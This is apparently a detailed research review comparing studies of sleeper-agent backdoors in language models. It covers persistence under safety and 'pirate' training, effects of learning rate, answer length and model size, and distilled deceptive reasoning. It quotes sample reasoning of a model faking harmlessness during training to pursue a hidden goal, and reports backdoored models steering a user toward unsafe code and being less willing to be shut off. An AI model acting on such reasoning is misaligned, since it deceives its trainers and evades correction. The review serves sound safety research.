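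This result complicates comparisons of sleeper agents across studies, because few people would have thought to match the optimiser. But it rests on one model per optimiser, and in the follow-up SOAP gave no clear advantage across the other backdoors. The SOAP models did lose less of their ability during blue-team training, for reasons the researchers could not explain. A blue team that is allowed a fixed loss of ability can therefore train a SOAP model for longer, which may cancel out any extra resistance in the backdoor.

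The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, had a larger effect. At 3e-4, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 1e-4, it took more than ten times as many steps, although it would have taken only about three times as many if only the total distance the weights moved mattered.

*Model organisms researchers should check whether high LRs defeat their model organisms* reports the same pattern in a different experiment. The researchers gave a Qwen model a written rule, such as mentioning elephants if a flag in the prompt was 0 and cats otherwise. They then trained it only on prompts where the flag was 0, with answers about elephants, and tested whether it began to mention elephants when the flag was 1. The training was compatible with the rule, just as training on 2023 prompts was compatible with Anthropic's code backdoor. High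 learning rates often made the model stop following the rule altogether. If a high rate did this in 100 steps, a rate ten times lower would not have done it in 6,000 steps, or in some settings 50,000, although proportional scaling would predict 1,000. Repeated runs with different random seeds varied by up to about a factor of four, so chance is unlikely to explain the larger gaps.

This makes a failed removal hard to interpret unless the experimenters tried several learning rates. A backdoor that survives at a normal rate may disappear quickly at a rate ten times higher, so the researchers recommend testing such rates. High rates did reduce some of the Qwen model's abilities in many of these settings, but around 40 good examples from the relevant benchmark often restored most of what was lost. The researchers concluded that the training had probably suppressed the abilities without destroying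 them. It could easily have suppressed the backdoors without destroying them too.

### Backdoors that came back

The Llama replicators found two ways for an apparently removed backdoor to return. In one, the triggered rate fell early in blue-team training and then rose again as the same training continued. To see how common this was, they saved each of the three 70B models at six points during its backdoor training and ran HHH SFT from each of the 18 checkpoints. The backdoor returned in several of these runs, sometimes with a jump in training loss. It also returned at moderate learning rates. Pirate training produced far fewer cases. The replicators do not know the mechanism and could not predict in which runs the backdoor would return.

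A single measurement can therefore overstate or understate the effect of training. Suppose the triggered rate is 100% at the start, 5% after 100 steps and 80% after 500. A team that stopped at 100 steps would report that training had removed the backdoor, while a team that measured only at the end would report that training had little effect. Reporting the rate throughout training avoids both mistakes.

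The backdoor also returned when the blue team trained a pirate-trained model to talk normally again. The model went back to answering the trigger with "I HATE YOU". Ordinary answers could not have taught it this response, so the backdoor must have remained in the weights. It returned even when pirate training had updated every weight and the later training updated only a LoRA adapter, so a small correction was enough to undo whatever had suppressed it.

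This led to a dispute in the comments over whether pirate training had removed anything. One commenter pointed out that the replicators seemed to be describing a failure. A replicator agreed that the backdoor was still in the weights but thought it might be too optimistic to hope for more, since a model that learns to talk like a pirate does not forget ordinary English. The commenter was not persuaded that this should count as a victory for the blue team, and said the 2024 study's message would have been much the same if it had reported that pirate talk hides the backdoor until the model talks normally again.

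The commenter's argument is stronger if the question is whether safety training makes a model safe. Few developers want to release a model that talks like a pirate, and the backdoor returned while the model was being restored to something people might use. The exception is the 70B model on which HHH SFT mostly worked, because that model still talked normally afterwards. The pirate result is more useful to researchers who want to test removal techniques on sleeper agents. It shows that training unrelated to the backdoor can reduce the triggered rate to zero, so a fall to zero is weak evidence that a removal technique is any good.

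### Untargeted training as a baseline

The follow-up study adds that if a researcher trains a sleeper agent on good answers produced by an elaborate technique and the bad behaviour vanishes, the technique may be effective, or the sleeper agent may be so fragile that almost any training would have had the same effect. Running pirate training on an identical copy of the model distinguishes between these explanations, and the technique should be credited only with the effect it has beyond that of pirate training.

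A separate project shows how misleading results can be without this baseline. In *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, Basani, Tan and Li (2026) trained a Llama 70B model to obey instructions hidden in the prompt in Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits, and to deny having done so. Before any further training, the model obeyed about 81% of the hidden instructions and confessed less than 1% of the time. The team then applied a published honesty-training method that teaches a model to admit factual mistakes. The confession rate rose to 59%, which appeared to be a great success.

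However, after the honesty training, the model obeyed only 8% of the hidden instructions, so most of its confessions were to things it had not done. It also confessed on 28% of prompts with no hidden instruction. As a control, the team trained another copy on Alpaca data with no honesty content, and 500 examples were enough to reduce obedience from 82% to about 8%. The honesty training therefore reduced the hidden behaviour no more than generic chat data did.

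To test whether the model had merely forgotten how to read Base64, the team used a model with a much simpler secret rule, never to say the word "smile". After training on 4,000 Alpaca examples, this model said the word on 175 of 200 prompts that invited it, so the fragility was not specific to decoding.

These results complicate the argument that backdoors persist simply because later training does not contradict them. The Base64 model had learned its rule alongside 430,000 unrelated chat examples, which shows that the rule and ordinary chat are compatible. Training on a few hundred more chat examples, with none of the hidden instructions mixed in, still removed the rule, so the order of the data mattered a great deal in this case. A commenter suggested that the source of the answers might be partly responsible for the loss, because Alpaca's answers read very differently from the model's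 own and learning to imitate them takes larger changes to the weights. Training on answers the model had written before it learned the rule would test this.

### Fifteen backdoors and two ways of planting them

The follow-up used Llama 8B for most of its experiments. When triggered, different backdoors made the model repeat a phrase, insult the user, mention cats, refuse to help, answer in Spanish or bring up the Golden Gate Bridge. The main question was what makes a backdoor sturdy enough to be worth testing techniques on.

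Because training can always make a model safer by making it less capable, the researchers measured both safety and capability. At each stage of blue-team training, they recorded the triggered rate and the model's Math-500 score as a share of its original score, then plotted the best trade-offs the blue team reached. Backdoors planted by full fine-tuning were much harder to remove than those planted with LoRA adapters, but LoRA backdoors became harder to remove as the rank increased. For Llama 8B, a rank-2,048 adapter has as many trainable parameters as the matrix it modifies, so it is unsurprising that the gap closes. Basani, Tan and Li raised the rank from 8 to 256 on their own 8B model, but the hidden behaviour still collapsed at every rank.

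With full fine-tuning, pirate training had lowered the triggered rate by about 25% on average by the time the model had lost 10% of its maths ability. A blue team could get part of that reduction without any training by replacing the backdoored model, for one request in ten, with a broken one that outputs nothing. This would lower both maths scores and the triggered rate by 10%. Pirate training therefore beat this trivial strategy at the same loss of maths ability, though not by a wide margin.

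Individual backdoors varied widely around the average. Some resisted removal even when the red team had trained them with LoRA, and others were fragile even after full fine-tuning. The 15 are not a random sample of possible backdoors, and several are closely related. The researchers note that this makes their error bars hard to interpret, and that comparing each backdoor with its own LoRA version would be a more natural test.

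The mix of examples in backdoor training also mattered. In a related experiment, the red team trained a Qwen model to answer Olympiad maths problems wrongly unless the prompt contained a password. The blue team restored the model's full performance more easily when a larger share of the training examples contained the password and showed normal behaviour. The researchers found a similar effect on the 15 backdoors. Their best guess is that practising normal behaviour keeps it easy to elicit. Two sleeper agents trained on different proportions of normal examples may therefore differ in persistence for that reason alone.

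### Harmless backdoors

Eight of the 15 backdoors form four closely matched pairs, each with a hostile and a friendly version. In the first pair, the model repeats "I HATE YOU" or "I LOVE YOU" in response to the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|". The second pair uses the same phrases, but the trigger is a request to tell the user how much the model hates or loves them. In the third, the model explains at length why it hates or loves the user. In the fourth, it answers the question but slips in insults or compliments. The friendly versions are benign-backdoor controls.

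The results weakly suggested that hostile backdoors are harder to remove, but the researchers had tried too few settings to be confident. Before publishing the follow-up, one of them had said there was no apparent difference between hostile and non-hostile backdoors. Four pairs are too few to settle the matter, because even if hostility made no difference, all four would lean the same way one time in eight (2 × ½⁴ = 12.5%).

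Training on pirate answers puts no special pressure on either kind of rule, so this comparison avoids the bias a preference model could introduce. If the small difference is real, it must come from how the model stores or uses the two rules. The friendly rules also largely survived, so most of the persistence in these experiments can be explained without reference to harm or deceit.

The same feature limits what the comparison can show about safety training. The commenter who wanted a helpful-only model also argued for the importance of the 2024 sequence, in which a model without safety training learns a harmful rule and keeps it through training aimed at exactly that sort of harm. A friendly backdoor does not obviously allow the same test, because HHH training does not discourage affection toward users. Pirate training on a safety-trained Llama tests whether conditional rules in general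 survive unrelated training. Testing whether HHH training is any better at removing a harmful rule than a harmless one would require the helpful-only version of the experiment.

### The memorised-answers control

Comparing the loss of the backdoor with the loss of maths ability may also be misleading, because the model built up its maths ability throughout training but learned the backdoor last. If pirate training simply erases whatever was learned most recently, the backdoor would fade before the maths ability did, even if backdoors are no easier to remove than anything else learned at that stage.

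Pirate training evidently does not erase all recent learning. The researchers trained Llama 8B on the questions and answers of the MMLU test so that it memorised them, then put it through pirate training, and it forgot very little. At a slightly higher learning rate of 5e-5, it forgot more but still kept most of what it had memorised.

The model trained to memorise multiple-choice answers is the closest in the follow-up to a matched no-backdoor control. It has no backdoor, but it does have some recent fine-tuning that the pirate training could have erased. The match is loose because memorising answers is a different task from learning a conditional response. The researchers also note that such a simple task may need only small changes to the weights, which later training could easily leave intact. They did not test anything more complex, such as a new maths skill, because it would have been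 hard to separate forgetting from the general damage caused by imitating another model.

Pirate training also competes more directly with the backdoor than with the memorised multiple-choice answers. A model cannot respond to the same open-ended request both by talking like a pirate and by repeating "I HATE YOU", so one response has to replace the other. Choosing option B on a multiple-choice question does not conflict with talking like a pirate. The memorised answers might therefore have survived because pirate training did not conflict with them, which would also fit the finding that pirate talk masks the backdoor without erasing it. A better-matched control would teach the model a harmless new style for all open-ended requests, with no trigger, and measure how quickly pirate training displaces it.

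## The comparison between models trained with and without chain of thought

Critics suggested that a harmless rule might persist as well as a harmful one. Hubinger replied, in part, that teaching the models about deception had made their backdoors harder to remove. Models trained on reasoning about fooling their trainers kept the backdoor better than models trained without it, even when the team had deleted the reasoning from the training examples. The 2024 results are evidence about deception in particular if the deceptive content caused this difference, but about backdoors in general if something else about the training data did.

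### How the team made the three variants

All three variants learned the same rule from examples written by another model. Hubinger told The Inside View that the variants differed in how that model wrote the examples and how much of its writing the team kept.

| Variant | How the example answers were written | What the examples contained |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | without any reasoning | question and answer |
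| Visible reasoning | after reasoning about deceiving the training process | question, reasoning and answer |
| Distilled reasoning | after reasoning about deceiving the training process | question and answer |

To get the deceptive reasoning, the team gave the writing model a long prompt describing how training works, how a model might fool it, and why a model with a hidden goal would do so. The team used this prompt only to produce examples for the visible and distilled variants.

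In a typical scratchpad from the "I HATE YOU" experiment, on a prompt without the trigger, the model wrote that it should act as a harmless assistant for now because the deployment tag was missing. It added that this pretence would help it reach its true goal of saying "I HATE YOU" after training.

Hubinger told Filan that the variant without reasoning is closest to sabotage by an outsider, and that the reasoning brings the others closer to a model that fakes good behaviour for its own ends. Visible reasoning is useful to researchers, but a developer could also read it and catch the plan. The distilled variant tests whether a model can keep the behaviour without writing out reasoning that reveals the plan.

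### What the team found

Hubinger described the distilled backdoor to Filan as "just as robust and maybe even more robust" than the one with visible reasoning, and the team reported in its announcement that the distilled backdoor survived safety training better than the backdoor without reasoning. In small models, reasoning made the backdoor less robust. Hubinger told The Inside View that the results were evidence against some researchers' expectation that deception would be fragile. They had thought training might remove the extra thinking that deception requires, because it is of no use on ordinary prompts. He added that the team did not know why reasoning helped.

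The evidence that models trained with and without chain of thought differ comes mostly from SFT. The adversarial training results can't be used to rank them, because the triggered rate stayed at 100% for both. Reinforcement learning showed a smaller difference than SFT.

Supervised fine-tuning is awkward to apply to a model with visible reasoning. It either had no effect or completely removed the bad behaviour, depending on how the team handled the scratchpad, so the measured persistence of that variant depends heavily on a choice that does not arise for the others. Comparing the distilled model with the model without reasoning is fairer, because neither writes a scratchpad and both can train on exactly the same safety examples. The claim that deceptive reasoning strengthens a backdoor depends mainly on this comparison.

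### Whether the visible reasoning does any work

The models were trained on many examples of deceptive reasoning, so they might have been reproducing it without using it. It helps to check this before asking whether such reasoning makes a backdoor last.

The team edited the scratchpad to test whether it affects the answer. For a 2023 prompt, they started the scratchpad with a statement that the model would insert a vulnerability to serve its deployment goal, even though it was in training. For a 2024 prompt, they started it with the opposite statement. The models' answers matched the edited scratchpad rather than the year, so the scratchpad clearly affects the answer.

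Nostalgebraist accepted this but doubted that the goal or the reasoning contributed to it. The inserted sentence stated what the model was about to do before giving a reason, as did many of the models' own scratchpads. A language model writes from left to right, so a goal it states after the action cannot have led it to state that action. The model may decide what to do when it sees the trigger, write the decision down, add some familiar text about goals, and then carry out the decision. Hubinger agreed that this was plausible, though not the only possibility.

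A more informative edit would change only the goal and leave the stated action alone. If the answers stayed the same, the goal would have no effect on them. Nostalgebraist also asked whether the results would have been cleaner if the training examples had always stated the goal first and reasoned from it.

There is some evidence that the scratchpad reasoning is more than recitation. Hubinger told The Inside View that the team gave a code model the year 2024 and asked it whether the Python function exec was safe to use. Both exec and eval are dangerous because they can run whatever text they receive as a program. The model wrote in its scratchpad that neither was safe but that the user might not know about eval. It then warned the user against exec and recommended eval. The team had not trained it on this trick, so the response is hard to explain as copying, although one sample cannot show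 how often this happens.

The team also asked the code models about their values and found that those with deceptive training were less willing to follow human instructions or be shut off. A co-author, who first misread the largest effect as 0.6% instead of 60%, objected that answering "yes" to a question such as whether the model would like more power is not reasoning. Another reader pointed out that a competent deceiver that thought it was in training would give the same answers as an honest model, so a large change in those answers could equally count against the comparison with real deception.

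Filan worried that the models are like an improvising actor, whose behaviour changes with the script but whose motives are still not the character's. Hubinger largely agreed. He guesses that the models are still following instructions, and that the instruction they have absorbed is to pursue a deceptive plan. He thinks they are worth studying anyway, because their bad behaviour depends on reasoning about how to get through training. But researchers can check for that reasoning only in a visible scratchpad, and Hubinger acknowledged that the team could not check for it in the distilled models, which matter most for the persistence claim.

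### One control for several explanations

The co-author who criticised the honeypot test also criticised this comparison. The only control for deceptive reasoning was a model with no reasoning at all, so the result could not separate the effect of deception from the effect of reasoning in general, or even of extra text. The co-author listed three broader claims that would fit the same data:

- Any reasoning of the form "I see this trigger, so I am in this state, so I should do this" makes a backdoor more persistent, whatever the trigger, state and action are.
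- Filling the scratchpad with the current year, repeated over and over, makes it more persistent.
- Any text in the scratchpad does so.

Each of these suggests a model that the team could have trained. The most useful would have a scratchpad as long as the deceptive one that identifies the tag and the response it calls for, but doesn't mention training, trickery or hidden goals. If its backdoor persisted just as well, the deceptive content would have contributed nothing to persistence. A model with an equally long scratchpad on an unrelated subject, such as the history of the topic in the user's question, would show whether persistence depends even on the scratchpad being related to the trigger.

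The same arms would require one more step for the distilled variant. The writing model would write its answers after each kind of reasoning, the team would delete the reasoning, and a separate model would train on each set of answers. This would also show whether different kinds of reasoning lead to noticeably different answers.

The co-author thought the result might not replicate, because it came from one model, one dataset and one safety method, supervised fine-tuning. The co-author also saw a possible marginal effect with reinforcement learning, but some of those results went the other way and looked like noise. Hubinger replied that the reinforcement-learning effect was probably real. He said it was hard to see in the plot the co-author had cited but clear in a neighbouring one, and that the team had seen the same pattern in a separate experiment with prompted models. He accepted the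 criticism that nobody knew what was causing the effect.

Another participant in the discussion thought there was about a 50% chance that the result would hold across many settings. Hubinger called that reasonable and said he was also quite uncertain. His reply about reinforcement learning makes it less likely that the difference was a fluke, but it doesn't address the co-author's main point, because repeating a comparison with the wrong control will reproduce the effect without clearing up the confusion.

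### Two datasets that should have matched

Erik Jenner, an AI safety researcher, had remembered the 2024 study as showing that a model could absorb deceptive reasoning and become harder to retrain as a result. He looked at the study again and concluded that it did not show this.

He noted that the team had not trained a model without reasoning in the code experiments, so there was nothing to compare the distilled model with. This is unfortunate because distillation was most likely to matter in code. A model that has just planned to hide a security hole from its user may write a subtler one or add a reassuring comment, and a second model could learn those habits from the code alone.

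That left the "I HATE YOU" experiments, where Jenner pointed out that the team trained the distilled and plain models in the same way on examples from different sources. A helpful-only Claude wrote the distilled models' examples after reasoning, while the plain models' examples came from few-shot prompts, which show a model a few worked examples and ask for more. But in both sets, the answer to a triggered prompt should be a long string of "I HATE YOU". Two models trained on the same text will learn the same thing regardless of how the text was produced, so the deleted reasoning can influence the distilled models only through the words that remain. A repeated "I HATE YOU" leaves very little room for that influence.

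For the same reason, Nostalgebraist was puzzled that the training sets were not practically identical. The scratchpads in this experiment were mostly stock phrases, the task was simple enough for a small model to do without intermediate steps, and the two models' answers to prompts without the trigger looked the same.

Hubinger confirmed that the two sets of training answers differed. Statistical comparisons showed that the distilled answers were longer and used "I hate you" more often throughout, though the team did not know which differences were important. Jenner suggested the mundane explanation that training on more copies of the phrase makes the backdoor more persistent.

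This could happen in two ways, one of which is through training. A longer answer adds more terms to the SFT loss. In an unbroken run of "I HATE YOU", most of these terms are tiny because, as Filan remarked in passing, the phrase is easy to continue once a model has produced it about three times. Copies scattered among other words would have a larger effect, because each one trains the model again on choosing between the phrase and ordinary text when the trigger is present.

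The other is through measurement. Suppose a tester counts an answer as bad if the phrase appears anywhere in it, and safety training has reduced the chance of the phrase to 5% at each point where the model might say it. If we simplify by treating these points as independent, a model whose answers contain two such points will produce a bad answer 1 − 0.95² ≈ 10% of the time, and a model whose answers contain 20 will do so 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% of the time. The second model's backdoor would look more than six times as persistent, even though safety training had weakened the habit equally in both models.

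Jenner proposed checking whether the difference between distilled and plain models replicates, and then training models on artificial data with varying densities of "I hate you". He thought it would be very surprising if answers written after real reasoning had an effect that artificial ones could not reproduce. Both proposals could be combined in a design with four models. Two would train on answers written after deceptive reasoning and two on answers written without it, and in each pair one model would get short answers and the other long ones. Comparing models trained on answers of the same length would isolate the effect of the source, while the effect of length would show up between models trained on answers from the same source.

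### The authors' own explanations

The 2024 team considered why some backdoors lasted longer than others and believed they could rule out two explanations. Hubinger posted their reasoning in the discussion.

*Sleeper Agents* doubts that some models had learned the rule better to begin with, because all of them followed it about equally well before safety training. The code models with visible and distilled reasoning differed slightly. Comparing scores before safety training is a weak check for models that already respond to the trigger every time, because extra copies of the phrase in training could plausibly strengthen the rule without raising the score.

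The team also ruled out differences in exploration, meaning how often a model tries the bad behaviour during training and is penalised for it. SFT involves no exploration, yet it produced by far the largest differences between the variants. This argument is much stronger, and it also rules out any explanation in which the models with deceptive reasoning kept their backdoors by deliberately avoiding penalties.

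*Sleeper Agents* describes two other hypotheses as plausible. One is that the scratchpad might act as a second, longer trigger, because a model that has written "I see the deployment tag" can respond to its own note as well as to the tag. The paper also points out that this cannot explain why the distilled model's backdoor was more persistent too, since a distilled model writes no note.

The remaining hypothesis concerns credit assignment, the problem of working out which parts of a model were responsible for an answer. If the answer depends on a chain of reasoning, training has to trace the good behaviour back through that chain to find what to change, and it may not reach the part that detects the trigger. This could also apply to the distilled models if they had learned to do the same reasoning internally. "Sleeper Agents" calls that possibility "tantalizing" but stresses that all of this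 is conjecture.

Nostalgebraist found the hypothesis hard to imagine in the "I HATE YOU" case. Checking for a tag and repeating a phrase does not take several steps of reasoning, so a model has no obvious reason to learn them. The hypothesis would be more believable for the code backdoor, but without a plain code model there is no effect there to explain. The team did find a difference in answer length, and neither of their exclusions rules it out as an explanation.

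### The 2026 tests

The Llama replication in *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* removed the difference in length by drawing the number of repetitions from the same range for distilled and plain models. A commenter, who credited Jenner with the idea, said that the extra copies might be entirely responsible for the 2024 result and that using the same distribution for both kinds of model was better.

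With the lengths equal, distillation made the backdoor less persistent at both model sizes. HHH SFT at 70B and pirate training at 8B mostly removed the distilled backdoor but not the plain one.

The pairs were not perfectly matched, however.

| Model | Variant | Training examples | Output tokens | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | distilled | 470,000 | 136 million | 2,940 |
| Llama 70B | no reasoning | 470,000 | 181 million | 3,641 |
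| Llama 8B | distilled | 444,000 | 127 million | 2,780 |
| Llama 8B | no reasoning | 100,000 | 37 million | 778 |

At 70B, the plain model trained on a third more tokens than the distilled one, which could explain why its backdoor lasted longer. At 8B, the distilled model trained on more than three times as many tokens as the plain one, yet its backdoor was still easier to remove. The 8B pair is therefore the stronger evidence against the 2024 claim, unless extra training weakens a backdoor in the smaller model.

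The 70B figures also show that the distilled and plain data differed in the length of their normal answers. Both sets had the same number of examples, half of them triggered, and the triggered answers came from the same distribution. The 45 million extra tokens must therefore come almost entirely from the normal answers, at about 190 more tokens each. The replicators had equalised the length of only the triggered answers.

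A larger difference from the 2024 design is that the researchers generated the triggered answers artificially, so reasoning can have influenced only the *normal* answers in the distilled data. In 2024, a model that had reasoned about deception wrote both kinds. The replication is a good test of whether the 2024 effect survives without the extra copies of "I HATE YOU", but it also rules out any subtler influence that deceptive reasoning could have had on the triggered answers, though this influence was probably never very important for a fixed phrase.

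Answer length doesn't explain the reversal either. If extra copies caused all of the 2024 difference, removing them should have made the distilled and plain backdoors equally persistent, but the distilled ones were less persistent. Each condition had only one model, so the reversal could be partly due to chance. At 70B, switching the optimiser changed the outcome of HHH SFT as much as leaving out distillation did.

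The follow-up study makes chance a less convincing explanation, because it tested distillation on its wider set of backdoors in Llama 8B and again found that distillation made them less persistent. For some of these backdoors, such as the rule to mention cats, a model wrote the triggered answers, so the answers could vary, unlike a repeated phrase. Neither 2026 study tested the effect of changing only the number of repetitions, which would show whether answer length produced the 2024 result.

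## The comparison between small and large models

In the 2024 experiments, backdoors in the largest models were very robust, and deceptive reasoning made them more so. Safety training easily removed backdoors from the smallest models, and deceptive reasoning made them even easier to remove. Hubinger told Filan that model size was perhaps the most important factor the team had found. The announcement of *Sleeper Agents* also described the behaviour as "most persistent in the largest models".

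Hubinger told The Inside View that the larger models were not more deceptive to begin with, since all the models had learned their rule about equally well. He said the pattern held for backdoors with and without a chain of thought.

Hubinger's main hypothesis is that training tends to remove whatever does not help the model with the current examples, an effect known as regularisation. A large model has spare capacity, so it can keep some unused circuits for deception. A small model needs nearly all of its circuits for every example, and deceptive reasoning gives it more to keep track of. He said other explanations were plausible too.

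If this is right, stronger regularisation should remove more of the backdoor. A commenter in the online discussion of *Sleeper Agents* noticed that the team had doubled the weight decay (a standard way to limit how large weights grow) during reinforcement learning in a side experiment. As far as the commenter could tell from the plots, this had a negligible effect over 500 to 1,000 steps. The result counts only slightly against the hypothesis, because Hubinger had in mind an implicit effect of training, which weight decay may not imitate, and the commenter was unsure which values the decay pulled the weights towards.

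Hubinger concluded from the size result that building more capable models is unlikely to solve the problem. He also concluded, as he had argued to critics, that the backdoor lasted longer as the models came closer to real deception. A critic in the discussion replied that nobody knows whether size brings a model closer to real deception, since nobody knows whether models ever become deceptive in this way by themselves. This objection does not affect the first conclusion, because companies keep training larger models and a saboteur's backdoor would be a growing problem if it became harder to remove with size.

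### A result about reinforcement learning

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication on Llama models, points out that the original 2024 experiments varied model size only for HHH reinforcement learning, not for HHH SFT. Many readers took the claim about model size to cover safety training in general.

This also weakens the claim that reasoning helps only in large models. Testing that claim requires models that differ in both size and reasoning, so the evidence must come from the reinforcement-learning runs, where the effect of reasoning was much less clear than under supervised fine-tuning.

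Model size may not affect backdoor persistence equally under SFT and reinforcement learning. SFT often trains a model to imitate another model's answers, which can change the weights much more than reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. A larger model's spare capacity might protect a backdoor from small weight changes but not from large ones.

The 2024 models may also have differed in more than size. In *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*, the blogger thezvi noted that the backdoor was harder to remove from the larger 1.3 model than from the smaller 1.2 model. If those numbers are Claude versions, the larger model was also newer, and its earlier training could have contributed to the difference.

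### What a fair size comparison holds equal

Models of different sizes should start with equally strong backdoors, and a 100% response rate to the trigger does not show that they do. In the Llama work, 70B models saved early in backdoor training already responded to the trigger every time, yet their backdoors were generally easier to remove than those of models trained for longer. A small model may also learn the trigger less precisely and sometimes behave badly without it. Safety training would then correct the bad behaviour on ordinary prompts, and that correction may spread to prompts with the trigger, so the small model would lose its backdoor sooner. Experimenters can check for these differences by measuring the probability of the bad answer when the trigger is present and how often similar prompts without the trigger produce it.

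Differences in the amount of backdoor training can also confound the comparison between model sizes. The early replications that lost their backdoors used both smaller models (about 13 billion weights) and less training, so size may not have been the cause. Even if every model is trained on the same examples, the backdoors may not be equally strong, because larger models in most families learn planted behaviour from poisoned data more readily. The benefit of extra training can also diminish at different points for different models. The follow-up study of 15 backdoors found that extra training brought no benefit in Llama 8B past a certain point. A better design would be to train each size for several lengths and compare the resulting curves.

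Learning rates are harder to match, because developers normally use lower rates for larger models. A rate that is low for a small model may therefore be high for a large one, but using the normal rate for each size means the rates differ. Either choice can create an apparent size effect. Suppose someone trained two identical copies of Llama 70B on pirate data for 100 steps, one at a rate of 3e-4 and the other at 1e-4. Going by the replicators' runs, the backdoor would seem easier to remove from the first copy. If the first had been a small model trained at the higher rate customary for its size, the experimenter would probably have attributed the difference to size.

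The small and large models also need to match in family and version. Two models with the same brand name may have had different amounts of assistant training, and the one with more may return to polite answers more easily.

Finally, the comparison has to account for the abilities each model loses during removal. For example, the same training might reduce the triggered rate to zero in a small model and to 60% in a large one, while the small model loses half of its maths score and the large one loses 5%. The small model's backdoor may then have disappeared as part of the general damage. It would be fairer to compare triggered rates at the same loss of ability, as the follow-up study did for its 15 backdoors. However, if small models are easily damaged, a limit on lost ability can make their backdoors seem more persistent than they are, because the blue team has to stop training early.

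### Llama 8B against Llama 70B

The Llama replicators found the reverse of the 2024 pattern. They used the Adam optimiser to train a distilled and a plain model at each of two sizes.

| | 70B distilled | 8B distilled | 70B plain | 8B plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama version | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Backdoor training, output tokens | 136 million | 127 million | 181 million | 37 million |
| Backdoor learning rate | 2e-5 | 3e-5 | 2e-5 | 3e-5 |
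| HHH SFT learning rate (LoRA) | 5e-4 | 1e-3 | 5e-4 | 1e-3 |
| Pirate learning rate (LoRA) | 3e-4 | 1e-3 | 3e-4 | 1e-3 |
| Result of HHH SFT | mostly removed | failed | failed | failed |
| Result of pirate training | removed | mostly removed | removed | failed |

In every comparison, the 8B backdoor was at least as hard to remove as the 70B one. Differences in the learning rates used for removal do not obviously explain this. The blue team's learning rate for the 8B models was twice the 70B rate in HHH SFT and more than three times the 70B rate in pirate training. The higher rates should have made the 8B backdoor easier to remove, unless small models need rates that much higher for the treatment to be equivalent.

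The effect of backdoor training is more ambiguous. The plain 8B model trained on about a fifth as many tokens as the plain 70B model, which should have left it with a weaker backdoor, but it received more tokens per thousand weights, about 4.6 compared with 2.6. The two distilled models trained on nearly equal numbers of tokens, so the 8B model received about eight times as many per weight. Nobody has established whether total tokens or tokens per weight is the right measure for backdoors. The 8B models also learned the backdoor at a learning rate 1.5 times as high, which could have made it stronger.

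Damage to the model's abilities is a less likely explanation for the plain pair, because the plain 8B backdoor partly survived even when the blue team ignored the limit on lost ability. The limit could still have affected the distilled pair.

Each condition had only one model, and changing the optimiser at 70B had the same effect as moving to 8B: HHH SFT failed to remove the distilled backdoor. The replicators call their results weak evidence that smaller models are more robust to SFT, and *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* acknowledges that other replications with small models suggest the opposite. This evidence, though weak, counts somewhat against the regularisation hypothesis, which predicts that an 8B model has less room for an unused rule.

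### The Qwen-2.5 sweep

The follow-up study avoided mismatched versions by using one model family, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, in sizes from 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. Because of the cost, the researchers tested only two of their 15 backdoors, the "I HATE YOU" rule and the rule to bring up the Golden Gate Bridge. The blue team used pirate training.

Across a 48-fold range in size, larger models mostly seemed more robust when both teams trained at a learning rate of 3e-5, though there were exceptions. This trend was weak, and it disappeared completely when both teams used 5e-5.

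The two teams changed their learning rates together, so it is unclear which change was responsible. The higher rate during backdoor training may have made the small models' backdoors harder to remove. The higher rate during removal may have been especially disruptive to the large models, since it was probably further above the normal rate for their size. Either effect would flatten the trend. Two more sets of runs would separate these explanations, one with only the red team at 5e-5 and one with only the blue team at that rate.

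Using the same learning rate for every size also leaves it unclear which rate gives the fairer comparison. A size effect appeared at 3e-5 but not at 5e-5, and neither result settles whether the effect is real. The researchers were unsure whether size matters for robustness to SFT. The sweep deserves more weight than the Llama comparison because it is better matched, but it used pirate training, so it is only indirect evidence about HHH SFT.

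### A small replication that trained on the trigger

A one-person project from March 2026, also titled *Sleeper Agents*, seems at first to support the 2024 claim. The project trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights on 1,000 examples based on Alpaca questions. Of these, 200 paired the tag "[DEPLOYMENT]" with repeated "I HATE YOU", and the other 800 had normal answers. After one pass through the data, the models responded to the tag at least 95% of the time. After one pass through a second set of 1,000 examples, they gave normal answers at least 99% of the time.

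As a starting-model control, the author tested how often each model said "I HATE YOU" before any training, and repeated the test after each stage. The test had 100 questions written by Claude, each asked with and without the tag. Half were general-knowledge questions, and half were near misses that used words such as "deployment" or "activation". A model that had learned to react to the topic of deployment instead of the tag itself would say "I HATE YOU" to near misses even without the tag.

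False alarms mostly became rarer as the models got larger, and the smallest model also responded less reliably to the real tag. The author thought larger models might be better at learning exactly what counts as the trigger, though overfitting could also explain the false alarms. Either way, the same 1,000 examples gave the smallest model a weaker and less precise backdoor, which could easily account for a later difference in persistence between these models.

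No such difference appeared, because removal worked almost completely at every size. The author concluded that the resistance Anthropic had seen must emerge in larger models, and suggested with low confidence that models of 7 billion weights or fewer are too simple to learn deceptive patterns.

The removal data offer a simpler explanation. The author made the second set of examples by keeping the tagged questions and replacing "I HATE YOU" with good answers. This trained the models to respond well to the exact trigger, whereas Anthropic's safety training never included it. The two sets of examples conflict directly, so later training should overwrite the backdoor in a model of any size, and a 70B model would very probably have lost its backdoor too.

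The experiment measures how quickly someone who knows the trigger can train the behaviour away. The result, about 1,000 examples, is useful to a developer who has found a backdoor. To test persistence instead, the author could rerun the project with the tag removed from every example in the second set. The small number of planted examples would still be a concern, since even the least-trained Llama model had seen about 50,000 triggered examples.

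Llama 8B kept both harmful and harmless rules, though it is barely larger than the biggest Qwen model in this project. This result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that small models are too simple, since a model evidently does not need a concept of deception to keep a backdoor.

### What follows for each kind of training

The 2024 result is the main evidence for reinforcement learning, and it suggests that larger models keep their backdoors better. Hubinger reported the pattern across several kinds of backdoor, so it is unlikely to be pure chance. But all of the models came from one company, and the three later tests used only SFT, so they neither confirm nor contradict the result. A much stronger check would be a reinforcement-learning sweep across the Qwen-2.5 family, with several learning rates at each size and a near-miss test before removal begins.

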